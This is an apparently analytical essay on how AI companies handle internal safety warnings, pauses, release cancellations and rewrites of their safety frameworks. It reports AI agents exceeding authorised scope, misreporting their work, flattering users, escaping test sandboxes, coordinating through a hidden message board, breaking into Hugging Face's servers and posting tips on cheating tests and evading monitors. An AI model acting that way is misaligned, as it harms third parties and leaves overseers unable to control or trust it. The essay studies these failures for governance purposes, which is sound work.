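Some of the largest interruptions of 2026 affected work that customers never see. By spring, Anthropic was creating simulated training tasks faster than its staff could check them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. In April the company froze all changes to the training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use and reinstated the faulty ones only after fixing them.

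In the same month, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. This is one of the few cases in which a company publicly credits a particular team with redirecting the others. An executive presumably had to agree, but the team had a strong case because theft of the model would harm the business as well as the public.

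The effort overlooked outside evaluations. In late July and early August, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own evaluations too. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August.

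Anthropic resumed the tests after adding software that blocks escape attempts as they happen. Outside testers now have to set clearer limits. For example, they should tell a model "You should not access the internet" rather than say it has no access, which may turn out to be false. They should also let the model try to break out of its enclosure under close supervision before the real tests begin.

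OpenAI stopped more of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It immediately paused research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restored them one at a time. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring increases the computing power needed for the monitored work by about 20%.

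Anthropic's pause on risky training is better evidence of restraint than its pause on testing. Pausing evaluations prevents accidents during the tests, but it also stops safety staff from learning what the model can do. If the company trains or releases the model before testing resumes, staff may have less evidence for an objection than if testing had continued.

Neither company has said who ordered these pauses. Altman defended OpenAI's decision, saying it had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The incidents are enough to explain why both companies acted, but not why the pauses lasted as long as they did. More than 1,100 AI company employees had just asked for a way to slow development. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left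 if OpenAI had not paused. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that both companies were also preparing to go public, and suggests that they were competing to look attentive to safety without falling behind.

Public statements at the time gave an incomplete picture. On 14 August, Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. On 31 August, it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks, and the pause had probably begun before the first statement. The statements are compatible because the pause covered only the riskier tasks, but someone who relied on the first could have concluded that safety concerns had not slowed Anthropic at all.

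Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify, instead of "ad hoc decisions". His objection is a good one, because staff who win a pause after an accident have no assurance that they will win the next one before an accident happens.

### OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical"

OpenAI had delayed a model for safety testing before. In July 2025, Altman postponed an open-weight model a week before its planned launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes him as saying the team needed to review "high-risk areas". OpenAI released the model about three weeks later, on 5 August. Caution was easier to justify in that case because anyone can download and keep an open-weight model, so the company could never have recalled it.

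GPT-6 Astra was a harder case. On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. A Critical rating halts development only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI specified new controls when it announced the possible rating, so it could continue any work that already complied with them.

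By 1 September the evidence was stronger. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI suspected the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra did well again and used two flaws nobody had known about. With experts guiding the assessment, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

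OpenAI used the delay to strengthen the model's refusals, restrict access to its most advanced cyber abilities and monitor it for unauthorised actions. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the models' own refusals, before any other safeguard applied. OpenAI also warned users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

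The company released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it announced the possible Critical rating. It acknowledged delaying parts of the model's development and release, but did not give the original launch date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

OpenAI's own tests suggested that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations where an agent could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how this test related to the model's training, and cautioned that the absence of failures in a test does not establish reliability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had also acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. Later in September, the UK AI Security Institute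 found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The safeguards addressed a real danger, but outside testers might have recommended a longer delay.

The rating was part of a formal process, because OpenAI had defined the Critical level in advance and attached consequences to it. The Safety Advisory Group should therefore have advised the chief executive on it. In its announcements about the rating and the safeguards, OpenAI did not say whether that happened or whether the board's safety committee took part. OpenAI was also under other pressure to delay, since it had just disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and faced a voluntary federal review. That pressure may have affected the length of the delay, but the test results explain why OpenAI singled out Astra, which had no part in the break-in.

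### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, it confirmed that it had cancelled the release. The company explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*).

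Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. These faults are worse in combination, because a user who receives a false report may not discover that an agent has exceeded its scope.

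Jain told journalists that the company had to find the right balance between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness". An agent that stops at every obstacle is safe but not very useful, and one that works around them all may bypass a security rule. Her description suggests that somebody had to judge how much overstepping was acceptable, rather than just check the model against a fixed passing score.

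OpenAI has not said who cancelled the release. The Safety Advisory Group could only have recommended the cancellation, while Altman, someone he had designated, or the Safety and Security Committee could have ordered it. An order from the committee would be the first publicly known use of its power to halt a release. Research leaders may also have withdrawn the model before any formal review. Because Jain was the spokesperson, her team's tests were probably the main evidence, but companies often ask a head of safety to explain someone else's decision.

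The cancellation had a commercial cost. Jackson (2026) points out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was due to power ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic in response. But OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra and planned to build later versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1, so it gave up only a modest upgrade, which is worth much less than a flagship. If Baker, Gibbons and Murphy are right, a chief executive will honour objections when this little is at stake commercially, even from a team that would lose a bigger dispute.

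Jackson expects cynics to call the cancellation a publicity stunt, but notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of dangerous models. Self-interest is a more plausible explanation. OpenAI's agents had recently got into an Australian health statistics site and US government websites, so releasing a model more likely to exceed its instructions would have been hard to defend. Customers also dislike agents that misreport their work. These motives don't make the safety concern less genuine, and they may be why the evidence led to a cancellation so quickly.

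OpenAI has said it will work on these failings in later versions, but Jackson points out that outsiders have to take its word for that. Jackson thinks the company made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it, since its competitors have strong incentives to release models that OpenAI would hold back. A regulator could do better only if it had access to the same tests and enough expertise to judge them. OpenAI could at least say which person or body cancelled GPT-6.1 without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

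### The cases by channel

In this table, "documented" means a company's policy or its own account supports the attribution, and "reported" means the attribution comes from journalists or individuals' public statements.

| Case | What the company held back | Who raised the concern | Who decided | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | Its launch, until March 2023 | Unknown | Anthropic's leaders (reported) | Leaders' own judgment, before any written policy (documented) |
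| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | No known delay; stricter safeguards | Staff who ran capability tests (documented) | Chief executive and RSO (documented) | Safety framework (documented) |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Its launch, for about three weeks | Unknown | Altman announced it (reported) | Unknown |
| Mythos Preview training, February 2026 | Three days of training, discarded | Staff who monitored the run (documented) | Unknown | Unknown |
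| Access to Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General sale; a successor followed after nine weeks | Staff who tested cyber abilities (documented) | Unknown | Company discretion, outside the RSP's requirements (documented) |
| Anthropic's security effort, April 2026 | Most new product features, until about early summer | Security team (documented) | Security team directed it (documented); final approval unknown | Unknown |
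| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | All access, for about two weeks | Amazon researchers (documented) | US government (documented) | Export control order (documented) |
| Anthropic's pauses, summer 2026 | Cyber evaluations and riskier training, the latter for several weeks | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's pauses, summer 2026 | Some training for two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
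| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Parts of its development and release, for several weeks | Evaluators and outside or internal experts (documented) | Unknown; the framework assigns the decision to the chief executive | Safety framework (documented) |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Its October release, permanently | Safety systems staff (reported) | Unknown | Unknown |

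## When have internal warnings failed?

Some OpenAI staff saw early signs of the accident behind the pauses of summer 2026 about six weeks before it happened. An internal warning can fail because it never reaches anyone with the power to act, or because the people who receive it don't understand it. A decision-maker may also understand it but decide that something else matters more, or the company may bypass the body that should have reviewed the decision. A veto does little to prevent some of these failures, though it helps with others.

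The best-documented cases all involve OpenAI. This is poor evidence that its competitors listen better to internal warnings, because OpenAI's staff have talked to reporters more than most AI companies' staff have, and the company has published fairly full accounts of two of its own mistakes.

### Microsoft tests GPT-4 in India without approval

In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before release. Late that year, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine on users in India without the board's approval. Some of the results came from an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

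The public learned of this in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, described it to the New York Times. He said the safety board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later acknowledged that an early version had been part of the test and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. The claim that the board did nothing comes from Kokotajlo, who was repeating what colleagues had told him.

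OpenAI's directors did not know about the test either. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a biography of Sam Altman, reported that the outside directors heard about it from an employee, who stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned it. Hagey also reported that Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. When Helen Toner asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one. Both stories help explain why the directors had stopped trusting Altman by November 2023.

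The Deployment Safety Board already had the right to approve or refuse, so a veto would have added nothing. The board could not enforce that right against a partner with its own access to the model. A technical lock would have helped more. If the software that serves a model to customers blocks any new model until the reviewers approve it, a product team cannot skip the review by accident, and anyone who skips it on purpose leaves a trace.

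If Kokotajlo's account is right, the lock would not have fixed the later problem, when the board had the information and authority to act but chose not to. Its members may have thought the problem minor, or they may have been unwilling to obstruct Microsoft's most important product launch in recent history. When Bing's chatbot launched publicly in February 2023, it insulted and threatened some users, and Microsoft capped conversation length within days. There is no public sign that the safety board gained stronger powers as a result.

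### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Members of the safety team later told the Washington Post that they had felt pressure to rush the tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. Futurism's summary of the Post's report, *We basically failed at the process*, takes its title from one of these employees. The same employee complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

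OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" on safety. Another representative, whom the Post did not name, acknowledged that the company had squeezed the review into one week, said this was not the best way to do it, and promised to rethink the approach.

OpenAI's rushed tests of GPT-4o indicated that the company could release it, so nobody overruled a finding that the model was dangerous. That September, the Wall Street Journal reported that a later analysis had found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. The company's system card, published in August, rated persuasion "Medium", a level at which its framework allowed release. Without access to the later analysis, outsiders can't tell which assessment to believe.

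Staff complained about the time allowed for the review, but the company kept its launch date. The review was hurried but real if the company would have postponed the launch over a bad result, but if it would have launched regardless, it bypassed its own review, which was only ceremonial that week. The test results were acceptable, so nobody outside the company can know which is true.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people can control a decision only if they have information, authority, independence and time. GPT-4o's testers were short of time, and more authority could have given them some. They knew what was wrong and wanted more days for testing, and a delay would have done the company little commercial harm beyond the loss of a headline. The right to decide when testing had finished would have been enough, and a chief executive would probably grant that more readily than a full veto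 over the release.

OpenAI seems to have moved in a different direction. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers of its newer models had only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Its revised Preparedness Framework, published the same month, also relies on automated tests for frequent releases. Faster tests are a reasonable response to a faster schedule if somebody already knows what to test for, but they are less useful against dangers that people find only by working with a model for a long time. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous abilities two months into testing.

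### Testers' unease loses to good numbers

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The model praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and in early May it published an account of what went wrong.

According to that account, the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the rewards that had kept flattery in check. The new version did well in the company's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. But some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. Researchers at OpenAI had been studying flattery, which the field calls sycophancy, but the launch review included no test for it, so the company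 had to weigh good test results against a few people's impressions. It launched the new version, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI wrote that the testers had raised concerns about tone and style but had not explicitly identified flattery. In November 2025, The New York Times reported a sharper warning from the team responsible for the model's behaviour, which had found the new version too eager to validate users, in over-the-top language. According to the newspaper, the company launched it anyway because it had done well on measures including how often people came back to ChatGPT.

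If OpenAI's version is right, the decision-makers had only a vague hint, and testers might not have vetoed a model that felt "slightly" off even if they had the power to. A test for flattery would have helped more than a veto. If the Times is right, the testers had the correct diagnosis and executives preferred the numbers, so a veto could have stopped the launch. In either case, the testers had only soft information, which leaders could not verify and had to weigh against quantitative results.

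OpenAI responded by promising to add tests for flattery and to let some users try certain updates early and comment on them. It also promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good.

That last promise is the clearest example in these cases of a failed warning that led to a stronger formal rule. Testers no longer have to back a suspicion with statistics before anyone may act on it. But OpenAI did not say who could invoke the rule or who would settle a disagreement about it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had exceeded its authority and misreported its work. The rule permits this sort of decision, but there is no public evidence that anyone relied on it.

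### Three teams see part of the problem

Several warnings preceded the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Each went to a different group, and none of the groups connected them.

In late May, an internal team noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents on a shared internal service, and agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that this information did not reach the leaders who later had to respond, but does not explain why. When reporters asked, a spokesperson repeated that, in hindsight, the company could have reacted sooner.

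The second warning came on 27 June, when a security monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to agents using the message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This warning did reach people who could have acted on it, since the on-call staff considered stopping the evaluation and decided that they did not need to.

On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the shared service caused an outage, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team removed exposed credentials, closed one known weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. The cybersecurity tests then resumed. The leaders of the response did not know that the message board existed, although colleagues had seen it in May and again in June. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, later wrote that the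 investigators' theory at the time was "wildly different" from what they know now.

The agents had rebuilt their message board by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the attack had affected its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Rosenbacke and colleagues credit the eventual discovery to a July audit, but OpenAI, in its own timeline, credits a security alert on 19 July and the investigation that followed. The investigators connected the company's agents to the attack on 20 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

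OpenAI published two accounts of the missed signals on the same day. The technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the shorter summary says "should have". The milder wording is partly defensible, because a large company's security staff see many odd events that turn out to be harmless, and it is easy to pick out the few that mattered after an accident. But the third warning is hard to excuse this way, because by 5 July two groups had already connected strange activity to the message board, and the people running the response only needed to hear from them.

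### Would a veto have stopped the agents?

The May warning failed because the team that noticed the agents did not pass on what it had seen to the people who later needed it. More authority would have done little to help. As a hypothetical example, if a warning has to go through three people to reach somebody who can stop a test, and each passes it on 70% of the time, it will arrive 34% of the time (0.7³). If the first person can contact the decision-maker directly, it will arrive 70% of the time. This suggests that a company can gain more by shortening the route than by giving new powers to the person at the end of it.

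In June, the on-call staff already had the power to stop the evaluation, or at least to ask for a stop, but they didn't understand what they were looking at. OpenAI later wrote, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that it first understood the break-in "primarily as a security issue". Security staff who find a misused service will look for the vulnerability and fix it. An alignment researcher might have worried more that agents meant to work separately were cooperating, because fixing one vulnerability doesn't change their tendency to look for another. Giving the security team a veto would not have supplied that insight, but requiring an alignment researcher to join the response might have.

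The decision to restart the tests in early July was the best opportunity for a formal check. If someone outside the team had needed to approve the restart, and had asked whether anyone else had seen the agents behave similarly, the May and June observations might have come up. The dissent report in OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines could include such questions, but only about training runs. The agents left their first messages during training, but the break-in happened during an evaluation.

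OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran this monitor on many training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The company estimates that the version in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The version available in July might have done worse, because the later one may have benefited from what OpenAI learned in the investigation. Still, the decision about where to run the monitor probably mattered more than anyone's right to stop a test.

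The company's changes mostly fit this diagnosis. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluations. It is also writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. The 30-minute rule for severe alarms addresses the mistake of 27 June, when uncertainty about an alarm let the test continue. Under the rule, an on-call engineer who does not understand an alarm has a reason to stop.

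OpenAI made these changes within weeks, and they are larger than the ones it made after GPT-4o's rushed testing. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI could not keep the accident to itself, because the victim was another company. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to demand that OpenAI preserve its records and stop the tests until it could show they were safe. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they also asked it to protect employees from retaliation for reporting unlawful or harmful conduct.

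### Who gets to examine the failure?

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, to examine the incident. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) credits the company for this but objects that OpenAI chose the investigators, gave them six days and decided what they could see. The investigators had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read much of it.

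The limits on the dates the outside review could cover matter most for the question of failed warnings. Jackson and Ford report that the investigators could examine 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini gives 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes late May, when staff first noticed the agents, and the shorter one also leaves out the decision of 27 June. The review was mainly about why the agents behaved as they did, which was a sensible use of three alignment specialists, so OpenAI's account of how its staff handled the first warning has had no comparable independent check.

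The board's Safety and Security Committee could have provided one. In July, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review. OpenAI's August summary of the findings doesn't mention the committee, so it is unclear whether members asked why the May observation went no further. They were well placed to ask, because they can question staff without relying on the company for continued access. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, pointed out that outside groups do rely on the company for access and may hold back as a result.

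### Staff who knew about the German wiki

In early September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a little-used German programming wiki. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits, many of them tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that unnamed OpenAI employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but the allegation was about executives.

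If the employees are right, the information had reached people with authority, who thought it better not to disclose it. OpenAI instead said that it considered the wiki incident similar to others it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for reporting this kind of behaviour. American law did not require a report. But after the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said it had refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but did not say when.

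On 16 September, the company published a procedure for such cases, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. Any employee may now flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), simple cases should become public within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which will generally include those that affect other companies, take longer.

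The right to flag a case could prevent a repeat of what happened in May, because an engineer who sees something odd no longer has to work out which manager to tell. The deadlines also help, since staff can expect an explanation if they have had no response by then. But incidents like the Hugging Face break-in would fall on the slowest track, and outsiders cannot check whether a deadline was met if they do not know the case exists.

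Employees who are overruled when they argue for disclosing a case can appeal to senior leadership. This works if a cautious middle manager or lawyer blocked the disclosure. It helps much less if the executives want to keep quiet, as employees alleged in the case of the wiki. OpenAI could let employees appeal to the Safety and Security Committee instead.

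## What happens when safety rules become costly?

A chief executive who finds a safety rule too burdensome can usually amend it, or disband the team that applies it, before she would have to break it. In the earlier model, she keeps a promise not to override safety staff as long as her gain from overriding them, T, is at most V/r + c, where V/r is the value of their trust and c is the added loss from an open override. If she can amend the rule instead, at a loss of m, she keeps the promise only if T is at most the smaller of V/r + c and m. With the earlier values (V = 2, r = 0.1, c = 12), she would lose 32 by overriding staff. If she would lose only 8 in criticism and trust by amending the rule, it will hold only when she would gain 8 or less by breaking it.

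Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their rules and teams since 2024. Some changes gave safety staff more power, but several removed a constraint shortly before it might have put the company at a disadvantage.

### Anthropic's first amendments

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if a model was about to reach a new level of danger before the matching safeguards were ready. It allowed an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second version, published in October 2024, made this exception much wider, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's danger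 thresholds without equivalent protection.

Loosening a rule can also help safety staff. In the same revision, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluation rounds from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

The amendment of 14 May 2025 is harder to defend. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic stopped requiring its new security standard to cover sophisticated insiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who propose amendments to the policy, also decided whether Opus 4 met the standard, so they proposed changing a standard they were about to apply. Anthropic published the change, and it drew mild criticism. For a narrow technical amendment, m seems to be low.

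### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It had promised to keep the risks from its own models at an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. In version 3.0, Anthropic commits to some measures on its own, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Other measures, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic no longer promises to follow alone.

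Three of Anthropic's commitments depend on competitors. Two are the promises to delay a highly capable model in certain circumstances. The third requires only "a significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard when matching it would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that none covers the most likely situation, in which a strong competitor has worse safeguards.

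Anthropic also removed a threshold that its models were close to reaching. Under the old policy, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher would have required an "affirmative case", a written argument that the company had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that this was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. The new policy has only a much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

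Anthropic has still done some of the work. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on 10 February, before any rule required one, and its new Risk Reports cover some of the same material. But staff who thought a later model had crossed the old threshold could no longer insist on an affirmative case.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rewrite. The first is that a company that pauses alone may let less careful ones take the lead. The second, as Williams and Freund explain it, is that the old rules discouraged honesty about whether a model had crossed a threshold, because finding that it had could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

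The second reason matters a great deal to evaluators. They have more power if their finding can halt a launch, but more of their colleagues will want them to reach a different conclusion. When a finding only goes into a report, evaluators can be candid at little risk, but the company can launch anyway. In Version 3.0, Anthropic moves towards candour by promising to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if competitors' models pose similar ones. Mowshowitz objects that the policy has no gate before release, and that a company can always produce a safety argument that it finds convincing.

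Anthropic intends its public roadmap to replace the old rules as a way of forcing teams to do difficult work. By 2 April the company had met two of the roadmap's goals. It had launched several ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. These are modest achievements, since starting a project is much easier than making it succeed. But Anthropic replaced the goal of launching projects with more detailed goals for the projects, which will be a better test.

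### OpenAI allows for less careful rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework added a clause that allows weaker safeguards when a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, said in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) that the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom. A spiral is less likely than he suggests, because OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support this claim. If OpenAI were at 5 on an invented scale of protection and a rival were at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3. A rival with the same clause could not respond by dropping further, because it would already be less protective than OpenAI. The clause still lets the least careful company set the minimum for everyone else.

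OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but a rival's release can make this condition easier to meet. Suppose a rival's release has raised the yearly chance of a severe attack from 1% to 10%, and OpenAI's release with weaker safeguards would raise it to 11%. The extra percentage point seems small next to 10%, but it would have doubled the original risk. An evaluator who objected would have to persuade leadership to consider the added harm itself rather than its share of the total. OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge any use of the clause, and it has not done so, so it has probably never used it.

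Other changes in the same revision drew mixed reactions. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk, but could now release a "High" risk model with adequate safeguards. The difference is smaller than it sounds because the old limit applied to a model's score after safeguards, which OpenAI measured by rerunning the capability tests with the safeguards in place. OpenAI now considers that method flawed and assesses the safeguards separately.

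OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and chose to address it through its usage policies and misuse monitoring instead. An AI safety researcher at another organisation told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable, since persuasion is hard to test before release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the update but criticised the framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are trained further for a particular use. Each change reduces the occasions on which the framework obliges anyone to listen to safety staff.

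By contrast, with the rewrite it announced in August 2026, OpenAI wants its framework to cover training as well as release. The rewrite was late, because OpenAI had said in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical capability, and that version was still in force when the company rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

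In 2025, a strict rule looked like a disadvantage because a rival might ignore it, but after the break-in, having no rule looked worse. Safety staff who want a stronger rule may have their best chance of getting one in the weeks after an accident, so they would benefit from having a draft ready.

### The Superalignment team's computing power

A safety team can keep its formal rights but lose the means to use them. In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. This amount was fixed, so it would be only 2% of the total if the company's computing power later grew tenfold.

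Fortune reported that the team never got the computing power it was promised, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company the same month.

Nobody outside OpenAI could have enforced the pledge, and people inside the company had no obvious way to enforce it. OpenAI didn't set yearly amounts, so leadership could reject any particular request without clearly breaking the pledge. If OpenAI had set quarterly amounts and a board committee had checked them, the team would have known within months whether to complain.

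### Teams and leaders that did not last

OpenAI later broke up other teams too. Its AGI readiness team considered whether the company and the world were prepared for AI with broadly human-level abilities. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and the company moved the team's work into other departments. OpenAI had also set up a mission alignment team in 2024 to promote the company's mission. In February 2026, the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had broken up that team and reassigned its members.

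The first two heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, each led it for less than a year. OpenAI moved the first, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, helped prepare the new framework but stepped down around March 2025 to work on healthcare applications. OpenAI published the framework a few weeks later.

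A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had put governance under the Safety Advisory Group and spread preparedness work across several teams. OpenAI later denied the Financial Times's report that it had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026. A spokesperson told Constantin that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). The newspaper's account and OpenAI's differ mainly over whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

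Moving people does not necessarily weaken safety work. A biosecurity specialist who sits with the engineers may hear of a problem sooner than one in a separate department. Constantin also found no sign that anyone had lost a job in the July reorganisation. But a safety head's real authority depends on knowing more than the chief executive, and a new head needs months to learn which tests are weak and which managers to trust. Frequent changes also make promises easier to forget. One former employee told Obsolete it was impossible to know what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it.

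Reorganising a team is also easier than amending a framework. Critics responded within a day when OpenAI published its new framework, but the company made no public announcement when Mądry or Candela left the preparedness post. The framework makes the chief executive responsible for resourcing the work but sets no minimum. The value of m for a team can therefore be close to zero. Anthropic does not set a minimum either. Williams and Freund suggest that it could commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for the goals in its roadmap. This would make it harder to shrink a safety team without telling anyone.

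### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The strongest case against Anthropic's rewrite comes from people who relied on the old policy. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses was bound to resist the Sirens. Employees had told this critic to hold Anthropic to it. Another critic wrote that people had made career decisions based on the commitment.

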